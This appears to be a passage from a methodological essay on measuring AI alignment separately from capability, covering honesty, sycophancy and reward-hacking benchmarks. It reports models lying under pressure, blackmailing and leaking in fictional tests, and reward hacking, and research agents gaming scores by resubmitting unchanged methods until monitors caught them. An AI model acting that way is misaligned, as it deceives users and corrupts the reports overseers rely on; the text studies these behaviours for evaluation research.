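The audit also found that capability can correlate positively with task success but negatively with good behavior. Its capability score, which combined MMLU and GPQA, correlated at +0.60 with success on a set of retail customer-service tasks. The score correlated at −0.44 across 21 models with avoiding misaligned acts (blackmail and leaking documents in fictional scenarios).

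Here too, the result was weaker with more models. On an expanded set of 40, the correlation between capability and avoiding misaligned acts was −0.16. Among the 19 added models alone, it was +0.07. This doesn't establish that the correlation has changed in newer models, because the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero.

To adjust for capability, Wang and colleagues then ranked the models on two tests and on capability, regressed both sets of test ranks on the capability ranks, and correlated the residuals. In the one clearly strong relationship, models that avoided harmful agentic tasks also resisted jailbreaks, with a partial correlation of +0.72 across 19 models. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their results should correlate if the tests work, and the correlation isn't evidence of a broader kind of safety.

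None of the other adjusted correlations was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that they are absent. With only 18 models, the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size was at least 0.62. The OpenAI study has the same problem with individual pairs of evaluations, since a partial correlation across its 13 models has to reach about 0.58 to be significant. Averaging over all 528 pairs gives a steadier figure, but it doesn't show how strongly any particular pair is correlated.

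### Developers and release dates

Capability and safety scores can correlate differently across many developers than within each one, and the audit's larger set of models makes it possible to compare the two. The table shows how capability correlated with two safety scores among each developer's own models.

| Developer | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding misaligned acts | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
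| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Weighted mean | +0.26 | −0.14 | |

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the more capable models tended to be safer on both tests. At Meta, Google and Mistral, they tended to be less safe on both. The averages are close to zero because these patterns largely cancel out. Each row covers very few models, and four models will fall into exactly reversed order by chance one time in 24, so Mistral's −1.00 is weaker evidence than it looks. Petrova and Burden's results are consistent with the Mistral pattern, though, since Large 3 scored 2.92 on their benchmark and the smaller Small 3.2 scored 3.05.

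Models with similar capability can also behave very differently. Among three models with about the same score on the audit's capability composite, o3-mini avoided misaligned acts 99% of the time, Grok-4.3 70% and DeepSeek-V3 19%. Adjusting for capability would barely change these gaps. They may reflect how each company trains its models, which an alignment score should measure, but they may also reflect abilities that MMLU and GPQA don't test.

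Fitting a separate line for each developer would keep differences between developers from being mistaken for an effect of capability, but most developers have released too few models for this.

Release date is harder to deal with. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.880 between capability and release date across 757 models. When *One Capability or Many?* (2026) adjusted a set of benchmarks for release date, the main capability factor's share of their common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

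Alignment training has also changed over time, so a researcher who adjusts for capability alone will attribute to capability any safety improvement that happened over the same period. Adding release date to the regression doesn't solve this, because capability and date are so closely correlated. At a correlation of 0.88, the margin of error on capability's separate effect is about twice as wide as it would be if the two were uncorrelated. Comparing models released within a few months of each other is simpler, but it again leaves few models.

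Comparing a model with itself avoids both problems. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) examined models before and after further training meant to induce misalignment. Such training can also damage a model's general ability, so a rise in bad behaviour might just reflect a less competent model. The change in sycophancy was almost uncorrelated with the change in capability (−0.07). For hallucination the correlation was −0.27, so models that lost more ability tended to hallucinate more.

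The researchers also paired each of these models with a control that had comparable training on different content. Across the behaviours measured this way, misbehaviour scores rose by an average of 0.261 in the models trained to misbehave and fell by 0.023 in the controls, although both groups lost similar amounts of capability. The content of the training was therefore the main cause of the rise. This method can show what a particular kind of training does, but not whether one company's model is better aligned than another's.

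### When the capability score is imperfect

Adjustment removes only the part of capability that the capability score measures. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Hot weather raises both, and the correlation between them is 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt leaves a partial correlation of 0.33, so ice cream would wrongly appear to contribute to the deaths independently of the heat.

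Noise in the capability score can also make two alignment tests seem to share something beyond capability. If each test correlates at 0.70 with true capability and they have nothing else in common, they correlate at 0.49 with each other. Controlling for a perfect capability score would reduce this correlation to zero. If a fifth of the variation in the capability score is noise, a partial correlation of 0.16 remains, slightly more than the 0.14 in the first example.

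Adding models won't fix this. A larger sample makes a false result of this kind more likely to reach statistical significance, because even a small amount of leftover capability becomes detectable.

A capability score can also be precise but measure the wrong ability. MMLU and GPQA rank models very consistently, but Wang and colleagues caution that these benchmarks test static knowledge, not planning or tool use. OpenAI's composite adds coding and mathematics, but it does not directly test how well a model works out what a user wants to hear, an ability that can raise sycophancy. Some of the remaining agreement between OpenAI's evaluations could therefore reflect capability that the composite did not measure.

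The choice of benchmarks can favour particular developers too. Epoch AI found that Claude models, for example, are stronger on agentic tasks than on mathematics. If agentic skill lowers the reward-hacking rate, a capability score based mostly on mathematics tests would make some of Claude's agentic skill look like alignment. A score based mostly on agentic tests could do the reverse. A capability-adjusted ranking is worth recalculating with several capability scores before anyone trusts it, to see whether the order changes.

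### Noise that looks like independence

Noise in the alignment score causes a different error, because it makes a test look independent of capability when it isn't. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models instead of chance. Noise shrinks a correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of alignment score × reliability of capability score)

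If an alignment test has a true correlation of 0.8 with capability and a reliability of 0.25, its observed correlation with a noise-free capability score is 0.8 × √0.25, or 0.4. *Safetywashing* counted correlations below 40% as low, so a test that mainly tracks capability could nearly pass as independent of it because of noise alone.

Adjusting such a score for capability makes it less reliable. Capability accounts for 16% of the variation in the observed scores, noise for 75%, and real differences unrelated to capability for the remaining 9%. Once the capability part is subtracted, only about 11% of the remaining variation (9 out of 84) is real, so a leaderboard of adjusted scores would mostly reflect noise.

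Wang and colleagues checked the reliability of most of their tests by splitting each test in half and comparing the two sets of scores. Tests with many separate items had reliabilities of 0.96 or more. The blackmail and leaking halves of the misaligned-acts test correlated at only 0.54, which implies a reliability of 0.70 for the whole test. Correcting for this lower reliability would strengthen the test's correlation with capability from −0.44 to about −0.53.

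Reward-hacking scores are especially likely to have low reliability. When most models cheat in only a few runs, chance differences in those runs can change the models' ranking, and a subset like EvilGenie's nine ambiguous problems offers very few opportunities to distinguish between models. Low reliability may also have weakened the correlations in OpenAI's study. If its evaluations had a typical reliability of 0.5, the observed average correlation of 0.107 would correspond to a true average of about 0.21.

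### When adjustment removes real safety gains

Regression attributes to capability any safety improvement that correlates with it, whether or not capability was the cause. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' training experiment, for example, rewarding beneficial behaviour improved most alignment scores but also raised the model's GPQA score by 4.7 percentage points. Adjusting for the higher GPQA score could remove part of the alignment gain, even though the same training produced both.

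The deduction can be much larger across a whole industry. Suppose that capability has no effect on sycophancy, but every developer works harder to reduce sycophancy with each new and more capable model. The fitted line will slope upwards because of that work. A developer that makes the usual effort will land on the line and get an adjusted score of zero, even though its work reduced sycophancy. The line predicts how a model of a given capability behaves after a typical amount of safety training, but checking for safetywashing requires knowing how it would have behaved without any. A positive adjusted score is therefore stronger evidence that a developer made differential safety progress than a score of zero is that it made none.

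An adjusted score also can't show whether a model is safe enough to use. In the ECI example, the line would predict an alignment score of 40 for a weak model with an ECI of 110. If that model scored 45, its adjusted score would be +5. That is higher than the adjusted score of either of the developer's models, even though they scored 72 and 81 on the test.

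## Measures built to separate alignment from capability

Subtracting capability from a test score is only as reliable as the capability measure used. Test designers can instead try to keep capability from affecting the score in the first place. *Safetywashing* recommends this approach and uses calibration as its main example.

### What calibration error leaves out

The Brier score mixes a model's calibration with its accuracy, as the earlier example of the 70% and 90% models showed. For a model that expresses many levels of confidence, the score averages two terms over all its answers:

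Brier score = E[(p(C) − C)²] + E[p(C)(1 − p(C))]

Here C is the model's stated confidence, p(C) is its accuracy at that confidence, and E is the average. The first term is the squared calibration error. The second, the refinement term, is largest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right.

The refinement term dominates the Brier score when models differ much in accuracy. Overstating confidence by 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the score, while raising accuracy from 60% to 80% lowers it by 0.08. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence, and another is right 80% of the time but reports 95% confidence. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.18, so the overconfident model looks better calibrated.

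Dropping the refinement term and taking the square root of what remains gives the root mean square (RMS) calibration error. It is 0 for the modest model and 0.15 for the overconfident one, which ranks them correctly. This change lowered the correlation with accuracy from 95.5% to 20.1% in chat models, from 98.6% to 2.5% in base models, and from 98.5% to 15.2% in image classifiers.

The narrower measure still detects real differences between models. RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, so chat training seems to have made calibration worse.

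Calibration error depends little on accuracy because it compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. A test of honesty can make a similar comparison.

### Honesty measured against a model's own beliefs

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the earlier *Safetywashing*, tests whether models lie. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes, made so that someone else will accept it. A model that repeats a myth it believes is inaccurate but not dishonest under this definition.

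For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt might cast the model as a politician's press officer and ask for a statement that would sound better if the rate were lower. Separately, the researchers ask the model about the poverty rate three times in neutral terms to establish what it believes. For yes-or-no facts like this one, they add two indirect questions to check that the belief is consistent. A second model then classifies the position each reply takes. The press statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts against accuracy.

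MASK has 1,500 such cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) and to lie more often (compute and honesty had a correlation of −59.9%).

But the honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model also gets credit when it evades the question or, as is common with weak models, has no consistent belief to contradict. The three models below show how much this affects the score.

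| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% |

The tiny Llama model lied least of all 32 models in the paper's full results. It was also honest least often.

The size and even the sign of the correlation between honesty and accuracy depend on how a benchmark scores the "neither" cases. Across those 32 models, the honesty score has a rank correlation of −0.55 with accuracy. If only openly honest replies earn credit, the correlation is +0.10. If we ignore the "neither" cases and take the honest share of the rest, it is −0.49. None of these results suggests that greater capability made the models much more honest.

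In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren and colleagues found that the negative correlation between honesty and compute weakened when they removed cases where a model had no belief. It disappeared on a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. A forum summary of the paper says the team is confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but is not confident that it declines.

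A later forum analysis found the opposite tendency. It compared MASK honesty scores with three ability benchmarks, using whichever models appeared on both leaderboards.

| Ability benchmark | Correlation with MASK | 95% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.15 | −0.21 to 0.50 | 28 |
| LiveBench | 0.47 | 0.15 to 0.71 | 24 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.70 | 26 |

The two findings may not conflict. Developers rarely test billion-parameter models on Humanity's Last Exam, so the later analysis probably left out most of the models that scored well because they knew little. It also included newer models, whose developers had had more time to train for honesty. One of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lied unusually often for its ability, and leaving it out raised all three correlations. MASK removed the most obvious way that knowledge improves an honesty score, but its design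 could not guarantee a correlation of zero.

### A sycophancy test matched to each model

MASK avoids prompts that claim new evidence, because they might change what a model believes. A sycophancy test can't avoid this problem, since a user's objection is a kind of evidence and a sensible model should sometimes change its answer in response.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that factual sycophancy is mostly a failure to weigh evidence properly. They told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim swayed the models by about the same amount in both cases, which is hard to explain if the models were seeking the user's approval. The models also followed false claims from experts, textbooks and lookup tools more often than false claims from the user.

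If that is right, a good sycophancy score should measure how well a model tells strong objections from weak ones. A test could do this in three steps:

1. Ask each model a large pool of questions several times, in different words and without pressure. Keep the ones it consistently gets right and the ones it consistently gets wrong.
2. From these, give every model the same number of each kind. Object to the right answers without offering support, and to the wrong answers with good evidence for the correct one.
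3. Subtract the share of right answers it gives up from the share of wrong answers it corrects.

Testing each model on a set of questions with the same share it knows removes the direct effect of knowledge. Models A and B from the section on factual pushback were equally deferential, and their flip rates of 26% and 14% differed only because B knew more. If each model knew half of its questions, both would flip on 30%.

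The score is the percentage of wrong answers a model corrects minus the percentage of right answers it gives up, so a model can't score well just by being stubborn. A model that never changes its answer scores 0 (0 − 0), as does one that always gives way (100 − 100). A model that corrects 85% of its wrong answers and gives up 10% of its right ones scores 75.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, come closest to this design. They sort questions by whether the model answered them correctly. They challenge correct answers by suggesting a wrong one without evidence, and incorrect answers by supplying a reference note. The last column shows the differences calculated from their averages over four sets of questions.

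| Model | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | +36.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | +9.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | −9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | −9.8 |

Qwen corrected the fewest mistakes but was by a wide margin the best at distinguishing evidence from pressure. The two Llama models abandoned right answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones. This comparison is slightly unfair to them, because switching to any wrong answer counts as abandoning the right one, while a correction must reach the right answer.

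The quality of the evidence also matters, because a careful model will appear to ignore corrections if the evidence doesn't settle the question. On TruthfulQA, where the notes came from retrieved Wikipedia pages, no model corrected more than about 17% of its mistakes. On the fact-checking questions, which came with passages chosen to settle them, every model corrected at least 79%.

Ma and colleagues also trained models to resist pressure. On the fact-checking questions, the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave up fell by 32.9 points after training. The share of mistakes it corrected fell by 53.7 points, so its difference score got worse by 20.8 points. Training models both to resist pressure and to correct mistakes helped, but each of the four models still had at least one set of questions on which the two skills did not both improve.

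Shapira and colleagues ran a similar test on current models. For half of their questions, the model's first answer is wrong and the suggested answer is correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted suggestions 21% of the time when they came from the user and 27% of the time when the same suggestions came from a source described as reliable. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic if only the user's suggestions are counted, but it rarely changed its answer for either source. Its near-immunity to users' opinions in other tests may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to change its answers.

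Telling a model not to defer to users also made it defer less to reliable sources. Across the frontier models, the two drops had a correlation of 0.87. Because each comparison used the same model with and without the instruction, differences in knowledge can't explain the drops.

Neither test fully removes the effect of capability. A model that knows more may recognise the right answer as soon as someone names it, however weak the evidence. A complete test would therefore also include unsupported objections that happen to be right. Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a change of mind by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is true. On that view, a model should give unsupported objections the same weight whether they are right or wrong. Reading evidence is also a skill, so the share of corrected mistakes will probably rise somewhat with capability.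 Developers should therefore report that share separately as well as in the difference.

This design works only for questions that have a correct answer. The nearest equivalent for opinions and personal advice is ELEPHANT's method, which presents a quarrel to the model from each side and checks whether its verdicts are consistent.

### A reward-hacking test of equal difficulty

The same approach works for reward hacking. To isolate willingness to cheat, a test has to hold constant across models the other three factors in the observed hacking rate: inability, discovery and detection.

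1. Choose tasks whose difficulty is adjustable, such as puzzles with a variable number of pieces. With no exploit available, find the setting at which each model fails half the time.
2. Plant an exploit that every model can use. To confirm this, tell each model in a separate run that it may use the exploit, and discard any exploit that some models can't operate.
3. Run the tasks with the exploit in plain view and an instruction not to use it. Have software record every use and every failed attempt.

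Inability is then 0.5 for every model, and discovery and detection are both close to 1, so

observed hacking rate ≈ 0.5 × willingness

The observed rates for the three invented models in the earlier example were 3.6%, 12.0% and 2.7%, although each model used half of the exploits it found. All three would score 25% on this test.

Step 1 takes a fair number of runs. With 100 runs per model, the estimated failure rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a model measured as failing half the time could have a true failure rate of 60%. That would raise its hacking rate by a fifth even if it were no more willing to hack.

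Hack-Verifiable Environments and Reward Hacking Benchmark come close to separating alignment from capability, since both vary a task's difficulty while keeping the same exploits, but neither tunes the difficulty separately for each model. Impossible tasks need no tuning, but they can look suspicious, as they did to GPT-6 Astra.

Matching has drawbacks. A stronger model must be given harder tasks for it to fail half the time, and these may also be longer, which gives it more chances to cheat. A planted exploit in plain view may look like a test to the model even when the task is possible. The design removes differences in skill from the score but does not control for evaluation awareness.

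### Holding the model fixed

Researchers can avoid comparing models of unequal capability by training the same model in two ways. They can then use any test, even one that closely tracks capability, as long as the training doesn't change capability. For example, the Brier score works for comparing two calibration techniques on a single model, although it is misleading for comparisons across models.

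A test whose scores are uncorrelated with capability makes it harder to pass off a bigger model as a safer one, but it doesn't show what made a model safer. A fixed-model experiment does show what a training method changed, though it doesn't show whether one company's product is better aligned than another's.

At OpenAI, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two copies of the same model with the same amount of compute. One copy received ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, they replaced 5% of the training data with conversations that rewarded beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The second copy scored higher on 44 of 53 alignment and benefit evaluations, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

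In a stricter version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The score for avoiding reward hacks on impossible coding tasks still rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The model learned nothing about coding tests from the added conversations, so the training seems to have changed a broader tendency.

The researchers ruled out some other explanations. When they used the beneficial-trait conversations from several fields but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly. The model trained on beneficial traits refused more often than the baseline on alignment evaluations (23.9% of responses versus 13.2%), but among cases where neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. On the impossible coding tasks, it refused slightly less often than the baseline.

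Although the two copies received equal compute, they did not end up equally capable. Besides the GPQA gain mentioned earlier, the model trained on beneficial traits from several fields gained 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Some of its alignment gains could have come from greater general capability. OpenAI's residual analysis can't be used to check this, because it compares released models rather than these two copies. The objection applies less to the reward-hacking result, since no amount of programming skill lets a model pass an impossible test honestly.

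On a separate measure, the two copies misbehaved on impossible coding tasks at nearly the same rate, 49.7% and 47.3%. Gains were also smaller on the 16 evaluations drawn from real use, averaging 3.6 points. The training probably reduced reward hacking, but the change from 0.136 to 0.400 is a favourable example of its effect.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) scored hundreds of training methods on fixed models and checked capability each time. Teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.8 invented the methods. Each method had to reduce one of ten alignment failures in a small open model with about 30 minutes of training. The failures included sycophancy and reward hacking, both in Qwen3.5 2B.

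Each failure had three kinds of benchmark. The agents tried to raise scores on three to five target benchmarks. A held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement carried over to new material. MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval (a test of following precise instructions) were the capability checks. For sycophancy, the targets were two parts of SycophancyEval and the Reddit posts from ELEPHANT, and the held-out test used questions with false assumptions.

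Chen and colleagues measured progress on each target as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The overall score was a geometric mean across the targets, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero. This makes it harder to score well by exploiting the quirks of one test. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

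For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, but the size of the improvement varied a lot. The best method for deception closed 82% of the headroom on its targets, while in Chen and colleagues' sycophancy comparisons, the full system closed between 23.3% and 29.4%.

To avoid mistaking inability for misalignment, the researchers used a model for a given failure only if its starting score on every safety benchmark was between 0.05 and 0.9. A score near 0 might mean that the model couldn't do the task, and a score near 1 would leave little room to improve.

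The capability check was weaker. It rejected a method only if the trained model's whole confidence interval fell below the original's, so losses of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and the winning method against reward hacking lost 10 points on GSM8K. The methods' gains clearly did not come from greater capability. But they may have come with a loss of ability, which can itself lower a hacking rate if the hack takes skill.

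The three capability benchmarks also don't test whether a model accepts valid corrections. Shapira et al. and Ma et al. both found that methods for reducing sycophancy tend to damage this ability, so a method could pass every check in this study and still make a model more likely to reject valid corrections.

The agents sometimes tried to game the scores. Monitors detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A human team that tries many methods and publishes the best one gets some of the same luck without cheating, which is a good reason to report results on a test that wasn't used to choose the method.

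### A random number is uncorrelated too

A developer that chose tests only for their low correlation with capability would end up with some very noisy ones, because random scores don't correlate with capability.

A useful test must also give similar results when repeated, agree with other measures of the same behaviour, and respond to changes that ought to affect it. Random scores would fail all three. MASK does reasonably well on at least the last two. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by 8.8 and 12.2 percentage points.

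One check on the sycophancy test would be to tell a model to flatter the user and see whether its score falls. In the reward-hacking test, allowing models to use the exploit should raise the hacking rate to at least about 50%, the share of tasks that each model can't do honestly.

### Why rules about fixed models don't last

*Safetywashing* expresses doubt that researchers will keep making fixed-model comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. Researchers in some fields, such as the detection of unfamiliar inputs, still commonly hold the model constant. Companies are less likely to do so in a product launch, because its purpose is to present a new model.

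A developer could still make the comparison privately and publish the result. It would train the new base model twice, once with its previous safety training and once with the current version. For example, the old product might have scored 72 on an alignment test and the new one 81. The developer would also test the two missing combinations, which are the old base model with the current safety training and the new base model with the previous safety training.

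| | Previous safety training | New safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 72 | 73 |
| New base model | 78 | 81 |

The new base model alone would have produced 6 points of the 9-point rise, and the new safety training added the other 3. The extra training run measures this split, while regression across other companies' models can only estimate it. Training a frontier model twice is expensive, but a developer could run the comparison on a smaller scale or repeat only the last stages of training. OpenAI's experiment changed just 5% of the data.

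### When safety ought to rise with capability

The table is also relevant to an objection to uncorrelated tests. The new safety training adds 1 point to the old base model's score and 3 points to that of the new, more capable one. If every developer adopted this training, alignment scores would start to rise with capability, and the benchmark would start to look like a tool for safetywashing.

*Safetywashing* proposes judging new safety techniques partly by how much they make safety improve with scale. A rising correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability may therefore be a sign of success, and a benchmark that has stayed uncorrelated for years may measure a problem that nobody has solved.

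The correlation alone doesn't show whether a method makes safety improve with scale or the test merely rewards knowledge. Developers can find out by training models of several sizes with and without the method. If safety rises with size only in the models trained with the method, the method is causing the rise. Chen and colleagues partly tested this by applying their winning methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements on the held-out tests persisted.

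Benchmark designers should therefore try to remove the ways that knowledge or skill changes the score without changing the behaviour, such as having fewer wrong answers to abandon. They shouldn't insist on zero correlation with capability, because any correlation that remains after that is a finding about models and how developers train them.

### What a claim of progress should report

A developer that says a new model is less sycophantic or hacks less should publish at least the following:

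- **The raw results.** Scores for both models on the same version of each test, with the number of trials, the margin of error and any tests on which the new model did worse.
- **How the test moves with capability.** Its capability correlation among recent models, and the capability scores of the two models in the comparison.
- **For sycophancy, both kinds of error.** How often each model gives up answers it reliably gets right, and how often it corrects its mistakes when someone offers good evidence. Results for opinions and advice belong in a separate line.
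- **For reward hacking, the opportunity to cheat.** How often each model fails the tasks honestly, whether it could use the exploits, what the instructions said, and how many attempts at cheating failed. The same detector should judge both models.
- **What changed in the safety training.** If the developer credits its alignment work, a comparison with and without that work on the same base model, including capability scores and refusal rates.
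- **Signs that the models recognised the test.** How often each one did, and how its behaviour differed when it did.
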